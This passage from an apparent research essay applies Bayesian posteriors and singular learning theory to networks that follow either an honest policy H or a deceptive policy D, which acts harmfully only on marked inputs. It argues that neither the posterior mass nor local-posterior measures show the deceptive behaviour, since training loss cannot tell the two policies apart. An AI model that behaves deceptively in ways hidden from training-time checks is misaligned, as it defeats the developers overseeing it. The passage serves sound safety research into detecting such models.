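The 1% would become a share of control only if someone averaged the predictions of all possible networks, weighted by the posterior. That average is Network A, which Murfet describes as a theoretical object that is hopelessly hard to compute and probably doesn't match any single setting of the network's parameters. The table compares it with releasing one trained network.

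| What the developer releases | Probability | Harmful acts per million inputs |
|---|---|---|
| The average over all networks | 1 | about 1 |
| One network, which follows H | 0.99 | about 0.0001 |
| One network, which follows D | 0.01 | about 99 |

The expected harm is the same either way, about one act per million inputs, but no individual network causes that amount. Similarly, in the bracket experiment, the networks mostly fell into two groups, one nearly always wrong on the omitted sequences and the other nearly always right, so few had an accuracy near the average of 31%.

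Posterior mass meets the first condition for a weight, since the masses of separate regions are non-negative and sum to 1. It also meets the third, provided that one uses the average likelihood over each region. The second holds for the average over networks and fails for a single one. The fourth fails in the same way. By changing the training data, a developer can change how often future runs produce D, but this has no effect on a network that is already trained. (If training instead resembles a search for the single most probable hypothesis, as one forum contributor suspected, even the link between mass and frequency disappears.)

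A developer could estimate the frequency by training many networks, but would need about 300 runs to be fairly sure of producing one that follows D, and would need a marked input to recognise it. For a large language model, 300 full training runs are infeasible.

Someone who gives deception a 1% chance may instead be unsure which region has more mass, and think there is a 1% chance that it is D's. If D's region does dominate, almost every run produces D. The overall probability that two independently trained networks are both deceptive is then about 1%, instead of one in 10,000, so comparing them gives much less protection. This kind of uncertainty may be more realistic, because the free energy formula usually gives one region nearly all the mass.

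### The neighbourhood of one trained network

Recent work applies the posterior to a single trained network by restricting it to the surroundings of that network's parameters, w*. The usual form of this local posterior is

p(w) ∝ e^(−nβLₙ(w) − (γ/2)|w − w*|²)

where β sets the temperature and γ determines how strongly the distribution stays close to w*. Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, call this the network's "local Bayesian model", and *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) uses the same construction for language models. It can make useful predictions. Hitchcock and colleagues used it to predict which training data would help a transformer learn when filled cells on a grid form a connected path, and retraining confirmed the prediction.

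A local posterior doesn't give a network a share of deception, even though it attaches a whole distribution to that network. Suppose, for example, that a parameter s has no effect on the network's outputs on training inputs, and that the network follows D if s is above 1 and H otherwise. Since the loss doesn't depend on s, the local posterior over s is a bell curve centred on the trained value, with a standard deviation of 1/√γ.

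| γ | Mass on D around an honest network (s = 0) | Mass on D around a deceptive network (s = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 84% |
| 4 | 2.3% | 97.7% |
| 25 | 0.00003% | 99.99997% |

With γ at about 5.4, the honest network would have a mass of exactly 1% on D, although it never runs D. The researcher chooses γ, so this number fails the sixth condition. It measures how close the network is to deceptive neighbours, which a developer might want to know before training it further. But the developer would have to test the neighbours on marked inputs to calculate it.

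Differences in loss on the training data can't replace that test. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, write a posterior with two regions as a mixture whose weights, π₁ and π₂, sum to 1. They then study how the losses on two examples vary together across the posterior. The part of this covariance that comes from having two regions is

π₁π₂ × (difference in loss on example 1) × (difference in loss on example 2)

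where each difference is between the regions' average losses. The product π₁π₂ is largest when the regions have equal mass, so a peak in the covariance can reveal a transition during training. If one region follows H and the other D, with the same average loss on every training example, both differences are zero and the term vanishes whatever the weights are.

Very small neighbourhoods contain even less information about alternatives. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) reports local posteriors for four attention heads and three feedforward blocks at six stages of training. At the smallest of three radii, a quadratic bowl reproduced the results to within 1.2%. Such a posterior describes the curvature around the current network and gives no information about a different policy further away.

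Restricting the posterior to one component doesn't make it measure that component's share of control either. The distribution is over possible settings of the component, and every network drawn from it still contains all the others. In Network A, for example, one could treat the stored weight of 0.01 as a parameter and sample around it. Because H and D agree on all the training data, the loss would not constrain that weight, and the samples could spread widely even though the network itself still gives D a weight of 0.01.
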